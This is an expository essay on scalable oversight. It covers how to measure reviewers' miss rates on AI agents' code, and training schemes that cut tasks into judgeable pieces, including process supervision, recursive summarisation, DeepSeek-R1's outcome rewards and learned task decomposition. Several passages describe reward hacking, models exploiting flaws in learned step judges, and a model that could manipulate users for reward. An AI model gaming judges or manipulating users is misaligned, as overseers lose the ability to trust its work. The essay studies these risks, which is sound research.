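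Someone who follows this strategy becomes more accurate, but she accepts every mistake the model makes on questions she can't answer. Her miss rate is therefore 100 per cent on the questions she needed help to judge.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment where participants' own knowledge would be of little use. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time. Its own answer was correct on exactly three of the four questions. People scored 55 per cent before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards, slightly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying its answer every time. This suggests using the score of someone who always defers to the model as a second baseline for any accuracy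 figure.

Later researchers have used the design for tasks other than multiple-choice questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user steers a model towards a result that she can't fully describe or reliably check. An expert who took no part in the work then judges how closely the result matches what the user intended. A group could test its reviewers on the reproduction in a similar way. A student would judge the agent's code with AI assistance, and a researcher who had already rerun the experiment herself would judge the student's verdicts.

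### Time, confidence and agreement

The time a reviewer takes per verdict is easy to record, but it shows how hard the work is to judge only if her accuracy stays the same. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for errors in the work of an agent that operates a computer. An interface built for the study, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and feel more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Anyone who had recorded only the time would have concluded that the work had become easier to evaluate.

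Times from everyday projects are harder to interpret than times from experiments, since a proposed change can wait a week just because the maintainer is on holiday. Most open-source projects take changes through pull requests, which maintainers can discuss and then merge or turn down. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) used what was known when each request arrived to predict how many comments it would get and how long it would take to merge. The predictions were only modestly successful, which suggests that comments and merge time depend a lot on who is available and how the team works.

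People's confidence is also a poor substitute for their accuracy. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment on MMLU, access to the model raised people's average confidence from 54 to 80 per cent, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 per cent, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When Recchia and colleagues had people check a model's long answers by searching online, people became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

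When two reviewers disagree about a piece that has a correct verdict, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20 per cent of the pieces, their error rates must average at least 10 per cent. High agreement doesn't guarantee low error rates, because both reviewers can be wrong about the same piece. The two reviewers who accepted all 100 scripts agreed perfectly. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is undefined for them because their chance agreement is also 100 per cent, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

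People's combined answers can also be wrong despite high confidence. Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of the four assisted participants, giving more weight to those who were more confident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, but it was right on only 81 per cent of them, which left roughly 16 wrong answers. On QuALITY, the combined vote had the same confidence on 89 questions and was right on 88 per cent of them.

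### Planting errors and counting the misses

Researchers who have no answer key can make one by putting errors into the work. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike proposed this method, which he called targeted perturbations, to measure AI assistance. Researchers deliberately make a model's response better or worse and test how well people can evaluate the two versions. If they keep the reviewers and the model the same and change only the kind of assistance, they can measure how each kind affects accuracy and the time people need.

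For the reproduction, the group could take scripts it has already checked thoroughly and put one serious error into each. One script might let test images into the training data, and another might compute the score on the wrong set of labels. A reviewer then judges all the scripts without knowing which ones have changed.

Suppose the group plants 60 errors and the reviewer misses 6. Her observed miss rate is 10 per cent, but 60 errors are a small sample. One standard way to put a range around such a rate is the Wilson interval:

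(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.1 and n = 60, the interval runs from 4.7 to 20.1 per cent. If the job can tolerate a miss rate of 10 per cent, we can't tell from this result whether she is good enough, because her true miss rate could be about half that or about twice that.

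To bring the top of the interval below 10 per cent, she would have to miss none of 35 planted errors, or at most 7 of 140. These numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes the misses are independent. If she is tired one afternoon and misses four errors in a row, or if the group plants the same kind of leak twenty times, the results contain less information than the same number of independent results would.

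The group also needs to include unaltered scripts, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, gave AI reviewers matched sound and flawed plans, and found that showing the reviewers more steps at once mainly made them reject more of both.

A reviewer will probably find planted errors more easily than real ones. The person planting them can only use kinds of error she has thought of, and the reviewer may well have thought of them too. A planted error can also clash with the code around it. A programmer who misunderstands a dataset writes every function to fit the misunderstanding, but someone who plants an error by changing one line leaves the other functions as they were. Reviewers who know they are being tested also expect to find something, and may look harder than usual. Finally, training tends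 to leave a model with the errors that reviewers overlook, while planted errors have not been filtered in this way.

Reviewers may miss a much larger share of real errors than of planted ones, unless the planted errors are unusually subtle. A group can make the test more realistic by planting copies of errors that its own reviewers once missed and later discovered.

Counting real errors has a different problem, which is that the total leaves out any error nobody found. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes an earlier study of a system at IBM, where people inspecting the code found 38 defects per thousand lines and unit tests found 8. Inspection accounted for 82 per cent of all the defects that anyone found in the released product. If any defects were never found, inspection missed more than the remaining 18 per cent.

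### Do reviewers miss more in larger changes?

The case for limiting the size of pieces depends on reviewers missing a larger share of errors in larger pieces. If a reviewer missed one error in ten whatever the size, she would miss half an error on average whether she checked one large piece with five errors or five small pieces with one error each, so dividing the work would not help her find more errors.

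Programmers often repeat the advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It comes from a study at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. Reviewers in the study reported fewer defects per thousand lines as changes got larger. But nobody knew how many defects the changes contained. The reviewers may have missed more of them in large changes, or large changes may have had fewer defects per line.

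A controlled experiment can separate these explanations, because everyone reviews the same code. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed either a large change or the same kind of work split into smaller, coherent changes. Those who got the split version reported fewer false positives and looked up more of the surrounding context. They did not find more defects or understand the reason for the change any better.

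With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on detection. Fewer false reports are also useful, since somebody has to investigate each one. Still, this experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of the idea that people find more when they review less at once, and its results do not support that idea.

Participants may abandon a long review, which gives experimenters a practical reason to avoid the large tasks that matter most for AI agents. *First Come First Served* (2022), a study of whether file order affects code review, planted two unrelated defects in a change spanning five files. The researchers stopped at five because they expected more people to abandon a longer review. A five-file change is far smaller than a 40-hour reproduction.

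A reviewer's expertise may matter more than the review process. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* summarises another study, which found that expertise was the best predictor of how many defects reviewers found and that changing the process made a negligible difference. A miss rate that a group measures on its most experienced engineer may be a poor estimate of the other engineers' miss rates.

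Researchers now have far more data on AI-written code, but nearly all of it concerns whether maintainers accepted a change. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers accepted 83.8 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 91.0 per cent of those that people wrote. The reasons for rejection included size and the fact that other developers had already made the same change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two later studies in which maintainers merged larger agent-written changes less often. In one of those studies, this was true of every agent examined.

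We can't tell from rejections whether reviewers catch more or fewer errors in large changes, because a maintainer may reject a large request because she found a bug or because it was too daunting to read. One study cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* examined rejected requests by hand. The most common causes were that reviewers had abandoned the request, that it duplicated other work, or that it failed to build or pass its tests.

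The findings are also inconsistent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies using the same collection of pull requests report opposite effects for size, acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include. For example, they disagree on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's.

Many of these requests may never have had a careful human reader. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written requests in popular projects and found that about 13,000 had any recorded review. In 7,625 of those, the only reviewers were other agents, which leaves about 5,350, or 16 per cent of the total, with a comment from a person. The share that people read may be higher, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. If maintainers merge code without examining it, their acceptance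 rate does not measure how well they can judge it.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests avoid some of these problems because they are quick and always or nearly always give the same result when repeated. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared such tests with human judgement.

The first comparison, in METR's *Research Update* (2025), was small. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes. Of the four that had passed the developers' tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't meet the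 task's requirements. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed.

In that comparison, METR's staff judged code for projects that they don't maintain. For a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of three other open-source projects to review changes to those projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, without knowing which were which. The AI-written changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real problems from open-source projects and scores solutions with tests.

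The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those human-written changes, although each had once been good enough to merge. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34 per cent becomes an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The 68 per cent comes from so few changes that its 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 54 to 80 per cent. At those extremes, the model with a raw rate of 34 per cent would get an adjusted rate of 63 or 43 per cent. METR's intervals omit this uncertainty. METR's main finding is better supported than the exact figures, because the gap appeared in all three projects and persisted when METR counted as mergeable any change that the maintainers rated at least 80 per cent of the way there.

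METR converted both sets of scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50 per cent horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because few tasks in the benchmark are long.

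METR says this doesn't show a limit on what agents can do. The agents couldn't revise their code after criticism, as human developers usually do several times. Later models may also do better than Sonnet 4.5, the newest in the study. Many of the objections were about style and other aspects of code quality, which tests don't measure. In other cases the code failed to fix the problem or broke something else, and the tests missed it.

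Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI notes that developers often write the tests in a pull request to check one particular solution, so a different solution that works just as well may fail. In a small check, METR found this problem in 1 of 27 cases.

Neither the test results nor the maintainers' verdicts in these studies are ground truth. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and nobody later looked for bugs in the changes they accepted. The studies measure how often tests pass work that a maintainer would refuse, but not the miss rate, which is how often maintainers accept work they should refuse.

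### Is there a time horizon for checking?

Researchers measure how well a model does tasks by its time horizon, which relates task length to reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined this measure using 170 tasks, with lengths based on how long skilled people took or were estimated to take. Researchers run a model on tasks of many lengths, fit a curve to its successes and failures, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, or another rate they choose.

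The same procedure could in principle give the evaluation limit s*. Reviewers would judge pieces of many lengths, and the curve would show where their miss rate exceeds the tolerable level. No such figure seems to have been published for any group of reviewers or any type of work.

A model's time horizon doesn't measure how difficult its output is to evaluate. METR (2026) warned in January that a 50 per cent horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, particularly where people can't easily verify the result. METR wrote that working out how much a model speeds up research also requires measuring the time people spend checking its output.

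The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) rates ways of checking coding agents by how well they scale, how faithfully they reflect what people want and how robust they are, not by the length of task they can check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measure of how much of a system's output people have to review to reach a set reliability. To reach 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's output and 29.6 per cent of another's, although the two systems' unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. This measure helps a manager plan how many reviewers to hire, but it doesn't measure how large an item each reviewer can judge.

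*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that nearly all of its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods. Older research can't show how hard it is to evaluate these agents' work, because deciding whether to accept one suggested function is a different job from reviewing a change to several files that an agent made while running commands and revising its plan.

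A single figure for the difficulty of evaluation might not mean much. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten models on tasks ranging from under five minutes to over two hours, and scored the results mostly by program. As tasks got longer, the average share of the work that the models completed correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. If the effect of length on checking varies as much between kinds of work, reviewers will need a separate curve of difficulty against length for each kind.

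Measuring each curve would take a lot of work. Suppose a group wanted to test a reviewer on pieces of work that take a skilled person 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, using 140 pieces of each length with one planted error in each. Writing the pieces alone would take 4,340 hours, or more than two years for one person. An agent could write them, but someone would still have to check that they contained no errors besides the planted ones, and nobody yet knows how reliably people can do that for 16-hour pieces.

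## What happened when training methods cut tasks into pieces people could judge?

Anyone who trains a model on human judgements has to decide how much a person judges at once, even when no one has measured the evaluation limit. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built training methods around pieces as small as one split of a question into subquestions, a page or two of a novel, or a single line of a mathematical solution. By 2025, developers of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, had largely turned to programs that mark only the final answer.

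### Splitting a question one level at a time

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted to train models on tasks that no single person can do or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Their method, iterated amplification, only asks people to split a task into smaller components and to do very small tasks themselves. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person can split this into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact. Repeated splitting produces tasks small enough for a person to do, such as judging whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

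Training works upwards from the small tasks:

1. A person does small tasks herself, and the model learns to do them by copying her.
2. She takes a slightly larger task and splits it into pieces that the model can now do. The model does them, and she combines the results.
3. The model trains on the larger task paired with her combined result, until it can do tasks of that size in one go.
4. She takes a larger task still, and splits it into pieces of the size the model has just learned.

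In each round, the model learns to imitate a team made up of a person and several copies of the model. The team only has to do slightly better than one copy working alone, so the model can learn from it even when the task is split clumsily. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits tasks and combines results, then produces the training examples.

In principle, each judgement the person makes stays small however large the task is. For the reproduction, she might ask whether the test data stayed out of training, whether the training code matches the published method, and whether the scoring script is correct. She would read three short answers and decide what they imply together, without opening the codebase.

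Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial problems. In one, a table maps each of 64 items to another, and the model must find where an item ends up after a given number of steps through the table, up to 63. A question with an even number of steps is split in half, so a 12-step question becomes a question about the first 6 steps and then another about 6 more steps from wherever those end. Questions of two or three steps need no help from the model. Once the model has learned to answer those, it can help with 4 to 7 steps, then 8 to 15, and so on.

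The model learned all five problems almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification required consulting an expert only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the problem, because the expert just had to show how to split questions and combine answers.

Mistakes did accumulate from level to level. Suppose a model is right 99 per cent of the time, and each question at the next level needs two right answers. The team then gets 98 per cent right, and after four such doublings it gets about 85 per cent. (The figures are invented and assume independent mistakes. A model that keeps training at the lower levels can do better.)

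Because the expert in these experiments was a hand-written program and every problem had a known solution, the results are not evidence that people can split real work this way, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out. The experiments do show that a model can learn from its own partial answers without the process breaking down, which was not obvious beforehand.

### Summaries of summaries

Three years later, a team at OpenAI led by Christiano and Leike tried a similar approach with real people and real text, training versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). A labeller (someone paid to write and judge summaries) took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Judging whole books would have taken over 50 times as much human time per example as judging the pieces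 did. The models were also limited to taking in 2,048 tokens at once.

A fixed program, rather than a person or a model, split each book into passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries at a time, and the model summarised each group. They repeated these steps until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 second-level summaries, and usually needed four levels altogether. The program also gave the model earlier summaries from the same level so that it could follow the plot.

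Labellers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries to train a reward model. Reading a passage of the book took them about two and a half minutes, and each comparison of its summaries took about one and a half. At higher levels they read the joined summaries instead of the book, and they were told to judge a new summary only against that text.

This kept every judgement short but hid earlier omissions from the labellers. If the summary of one passage left out a murder, the labeller at the next level had no way of knowing, and she would give a good mark to a summary that faithfully reflected the faulty text in front of her. She would miss nearly every event omitted lower down, even if she did her own task perfectly. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the underlying part of the book, with the lower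 summaries as an aid. They chose the simpler version because the models had a short memory and checking against the book would have meant more work for labellers.

OpenAI tested the whole procedure on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site for readers. None of the books were in the models' training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15 per cent got a 5. A 6 is about the average for a summary by a person, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). On average, the models' summaries were much worse than people's.

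The ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any of the separate summarising tasks. Many summaries read like lists of events, and the models often mixed up characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. The passage alone didn't make the meaning clear, but the rest of the chapter did.

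More training at the higher levels did not fix this. The team first trained models on the opening passages of each book and the single summary that combined them. A model trained only on these did about as well on whole books as one trained at every level. The last large model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Wu and colleagues suggested several reasons for the decline. Labellers agreed with one another less when the summaries they had to read were incoherent, so their judgements became less useful at higher levels. Training at every level also drew only about a third of its tasks from passages of the book, compared with roughly nine in ten in a real run. But these reasons did not fully explain it, and the team could not rule out a bug.

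The researchers listed the length of the passages among their mistakes. The reward model had learned less well than in an earlier project on short online posts, and they thought shorter passages would have shown sooner whether the method worked. The marriage proposal is a reason to make passages longer, since a shorter one would have contained even fewer clues, and shorter passages also mean more summaries to join. Without a comparison of different lengths, it's hard to say which effect is larger. The experiment does show that keeping each piece within the evaluation limit isn't enough if the reviewer checks it against material that may be wrong.

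### Marking one line at a time

The next experiments used much smaller pieces. A model can write its solution to a math problem as a series of short lines, and people can judge each one. Judging each line is called process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which means judging only the final result.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using primary-school problems. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers correctly answered 12, but its solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". Someone who checked only the answer would accept this solution, but a child who tried to learn from it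 would be confused.

The team therefore measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. The models in the table either trained on final answers alone or imitated complete solutions written by people. For some of them, a reward model also picked the best of 96 attempts.

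| Training | Reward model | Final-answer error (%) | Reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | None | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Written solutions | None | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Judges outcomes | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Written solutions | Judges outcomes | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Written solutions | Judges steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Models trained only on final answers got nearly as many problems right as models trained on written solutions, even though a final answer is only a few tokens long and a written solution has hundreds. But the models trained only on final answers more often reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

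To train the reward model that judged steps, people compared each of 1,560 solutions with a correct one and marked the first major mistake, which produced 9,856 step labels, or about six per solution. Judging steps had only a small advantage over judging outcomes (3.5 against 4.4 per cent), well within the uncertainty. The reward model trained on outcomes had apparently learned to recognise bad steps without step labels. Its step predictions matched people's labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

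Making the pieces small did not make reviewers agree, even about primary-school arithmetic. Two people checked each solution for the reasoning error. For the model in the first row, both found a mistake in 7.9 per cent of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7 per cent. They therefore disagreed about nearly a quarter of the solutions. (The 19.8 per cent in the table is the average of the two figures.)

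A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with harder problems, a stronger model (GPT-4) and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. The labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution.

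Under the labelling instructions, a step was acceptable only if it was correct and reasonable and contained only computations that a labeller could easily verify. Labellers had to mark a correct step as negative if it was too big to check. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a later project that covers other subjects as well as mathematics, has the same condition: a step is bad if verifying it "requires extensive effort". Both teams in effect trained their reward models to give higher scores to steps small enough to check.

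Building solutions one step at a time also caused problems. In the first phase of the OpenAI project, labellers chose each step from those the model offered, or wrote their own if all of them were bad. The solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that led nowhere, or needed constant correction. The team soon switched to having the model write complete solutions without waiting for approval of each step. People then marked these solutions step by step, and about 95 per cent of the labels come from this second phase.

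A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 98 per cent each scores 82 per cent. It chose from up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to each, it picked a correct one 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model that judged outcomes and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

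These two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the team ran a fairer test. They used the large step-judging model instead of people to mark the same solutions both ways, then trained smaller reward models on the results. Judging steps worked better at every amount of data. The team's explanation was that most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong gives little information, while marking its steps shows where it went wrong. They also thought this could explain why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference, since a small number of step labels does about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

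Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. They added that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics. Two features of the experiment make it weaker evidence about the evaluation limit. First, the labellers knew the correct final answer to each problem, which a reviewer of new research would not. Second, the team used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model could not learn to write wrong solutions that scored well.

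### Why developers went back to judging whole answers

At first, researchers tried to keep the small units but label them without people. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes several later projects that do this. Usually, a program takes a partial solution, has a model finish it many times, and counts how many attempts reach the right answer. If few do, the last step in the partial solution was probably bad. This is much cheaper than paying labellers, but because the label depends on the final answer, the method works only where someone can check that answer.

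Developers of reasoning models then found that they could often do without step labels. Mai and colleagues note that the exact methods behind OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, are unknown. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the company's own methods in detail. The reward for its first version, R1-Zero, depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the right format, so nobody judged the reasoning. A program checked mathematical answers against known solutions and ran code against tests.

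The model wrote 16 responses to each question. If rᵢ is the reward for response i, training made that response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses have the right answer and earn 1, and the others earn 0 (leaving format aside). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every line in a response gets the same advantage, so if a right answer depends on a mistaken line, training makes that line more likely too.

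A single response from R1-Zero could run to 65,536 tokens, 32 times as much text as Wu and colleagues' models could take in at once. DeepSeek's program could mark it instantly because it checked only the final answer. The training settings imply that the program marked about 5.3 million responses, roughly 70 times the number of solutions that people labelled for Lightman and colleagues. Each verdict contained less information than a set of step labels, but this mattered much less because verdicts were so easy to produce. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

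DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen large-scale training lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computation and complicated the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, the company had tried step-judging reward models early on and given them up because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and the correctness of intermediate steps was hard to judge.

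Reward hacking affects any learned judge, and DeepSeek rejected learned judges of outcomes for the same reason. That is a reason to check with programs, but it has little bearing on how large a piece should be. The other objection, that steps are hard to define and judge, does bear on size. In the reproduction, a step could be a line of code, a function or a decision about which examples to exclude, and a reviewer may not know until much later whether an early decision was sound.

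Other researchers have found similar problems with learned step judges. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can exploit systematic flaws in these judges. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that they typically fail on problems harder than those in the two sets used in most of this work. These problems make Lightman and colleagues' result a weaker guide to training, since their reward models were never tested against a model that was being trained to score well on them.

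With outcome rewards, a model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its responses are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge for the methods that followed DeepSeek's, one of which leaves such questions out. An agent that never completes a 40-hour reproduction would learn nothing from a reward for the complete job, but it could learn from rewards for the data script or the training loop. Smaller pieces therefore remain useful for hard tasks, even if a program can check the outcome.

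Judging only the answer also does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. People who want to read the steps may have to accept slightly worse performance.

DeepSeek still used reward models where no program could check the answer. The helpfulness model was trained on the preferences of another model, DeepSeek-V3, and judged only the final summary that the user sees, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The safety model judged the entire response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

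The success of this approach removed much of the performance argument for small units in mathematics and programming, but not the safety argument. A model trained on outcomes may still reach them in ways nobody wants, as Uesato and colleagues' models did through faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suggested using outcomes when success can be measured reliably and completely, and judging the process otherwise. They also pointed out that a model rewarded for users' overall satisfaction can get more reward by manipulating them, whereas judging each action on its merits doesn't reward the model for changing what users will say later.

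Tasks without a good measure of success are often those whose steps are hardest to judge. *PRO-Step* observes that most research on step judges concerns formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is right. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended work by agents often has no verifiable answer for each step, and considers it too early to rank step supervision against other methods of scalable oversight for such work. Some researchers are working on particular fields. *BioPRM* (2026), for example, trains a model to judge each step of a laboratory protocol and, separately, the protocol as a whole.

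*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes that a model build its solution from components with declared input and output types, so that a program can check each component against its declaration. People then don't have to label steps, and there is no learned judge for the model to fool. However, the check covers only what the declaration contains. It could confirm that a data script returns a list of labeled images, but would not by itself reveal that some of those images are also in the test set.

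### Training a model to do the splitting

In all these methods, a person, a fixed program or the layout of the text determined where one piece ended and the next began. In 2021, Wu and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to split the task instead. In 2025, Mai and colleagues proposed a way to train a model to do this.

Their scheme has a planner, which may be far more capable than people, and a weaker model with roughly human ability, which developers regularly retrain to match what people want. The planner splits a hard task into pieces. The weaker model solves each piece and also judges the solution. The planner then combines the solutions, and a rule-based program checks whether the complete result is correct. If R is the reward for the complete result and rᵢ is the judge's reward for piece i, the planner learns from the total:

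R + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The judge never has to assess the complete result, which is assumed to be too complex for it. The scheme therefore depends on good pieces combining into a good result.

Mai and colleagues want the pieces to be about as complex as a judge with human-level ability can understand and verify. If the pieces were simpler, more of the difficult logic would move into the combining step, which the judge doesn't see. This is a reason to use large pieces besides saving people time.

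The reward as written may instead push the planner to split the task too finely. If each approved piece earns one point, a planner gets 40 points for cutting the reproduction into 40 trivial pieces but only 10 for cutting it into 10 substantial ones. Averaging the judge's rewards rather than summing them would remove this incentive.

The scheme also needs a program that can check the complete result. Such a program exists for a mathematical problem with a known answer, and the judge's job is to make sure that the pieces also respect what people want. For the reproduction, a program could compare the agent's score with the published one, but as with any outcome reward, the agent could pass by using leaked data.

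This is still a plan. The project's website, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, lists three aims for training the planner: it should write its pieces in a fixed format, keep each piece within a weaker model's ability, and get the final task right. The website lists the 2025 position paper and a talk as outputs, but no experimental results. Mai and colleagues suggest testing the idea by sandwiching, with non-experts judging the pieces of a task.

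*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that splitting probably won't be enough for fuzzy research tasks, because the pieces will still require judgement. It also argues that existing methods can't combine uncertain answers whose errors are related. A planner could split the question of why the agent's score differs from the published one into questions about the data, the training and the scoring, but someone would still have to weigh the answers.

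Another option is to leave the task whole and divide the judging. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that don't split easily and that no single expert can verify. It uses complementary labels, which experts give by ruling out a wrong answer, without having to know the right one. A statistician might rule out chance as the cause of the difference in scores, and a specialist in the dataset might rule out the choice of images. A model could learn from both judgments even if neither expert knew the real cause.

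## Why not make the pieces as small as possible?

Every cut in a job adds the fixed work of writing instructions, picking up the context and joining the results. This added work is a reason not to cut the job as finely as possible, even if people judge small pieces more reliably than large ones.

Splitting a task also creates errors in how the pieces fit together. Two scripts can each be correct and still not work together, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time will approve both.

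### People who see only a fragment

In 2018, Ought, a research organisation, began testing how much people can do when work is split into very small pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea, which is to solve hard problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who don't know the big picture. A person with 15 minutes could do far more if she could pass up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, each with 15 minutes and 100 copies of her own. Iterated amplification, the training method that splits questions level by level, relies on the same hope.

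In the autumn of 2018, Ought asked programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left the code and notes to a player who had not seen the earlier work. A person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, which is within the range for one person, although the time was spread unevenly.

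One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read what others had tried. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the rest. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, one wrong line of code survived to the end because ten minutes was too short to find a bug in a program that size.

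Ought didn't rigorously compare the relay with solo work, and the players might have improved with practice. An AI system can also read ten pages of notes in seconds, so it can pick up the context much faster than these players did. But the reviewer is still a person, and she has to pick up the context again for every piece she judges.

Small pieces can also make it easier to get started. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, people who take on very small programming tasks can begin editing at once because someone has already set up the code in their working environment. But this approach also divides one developer's task among several contributors.

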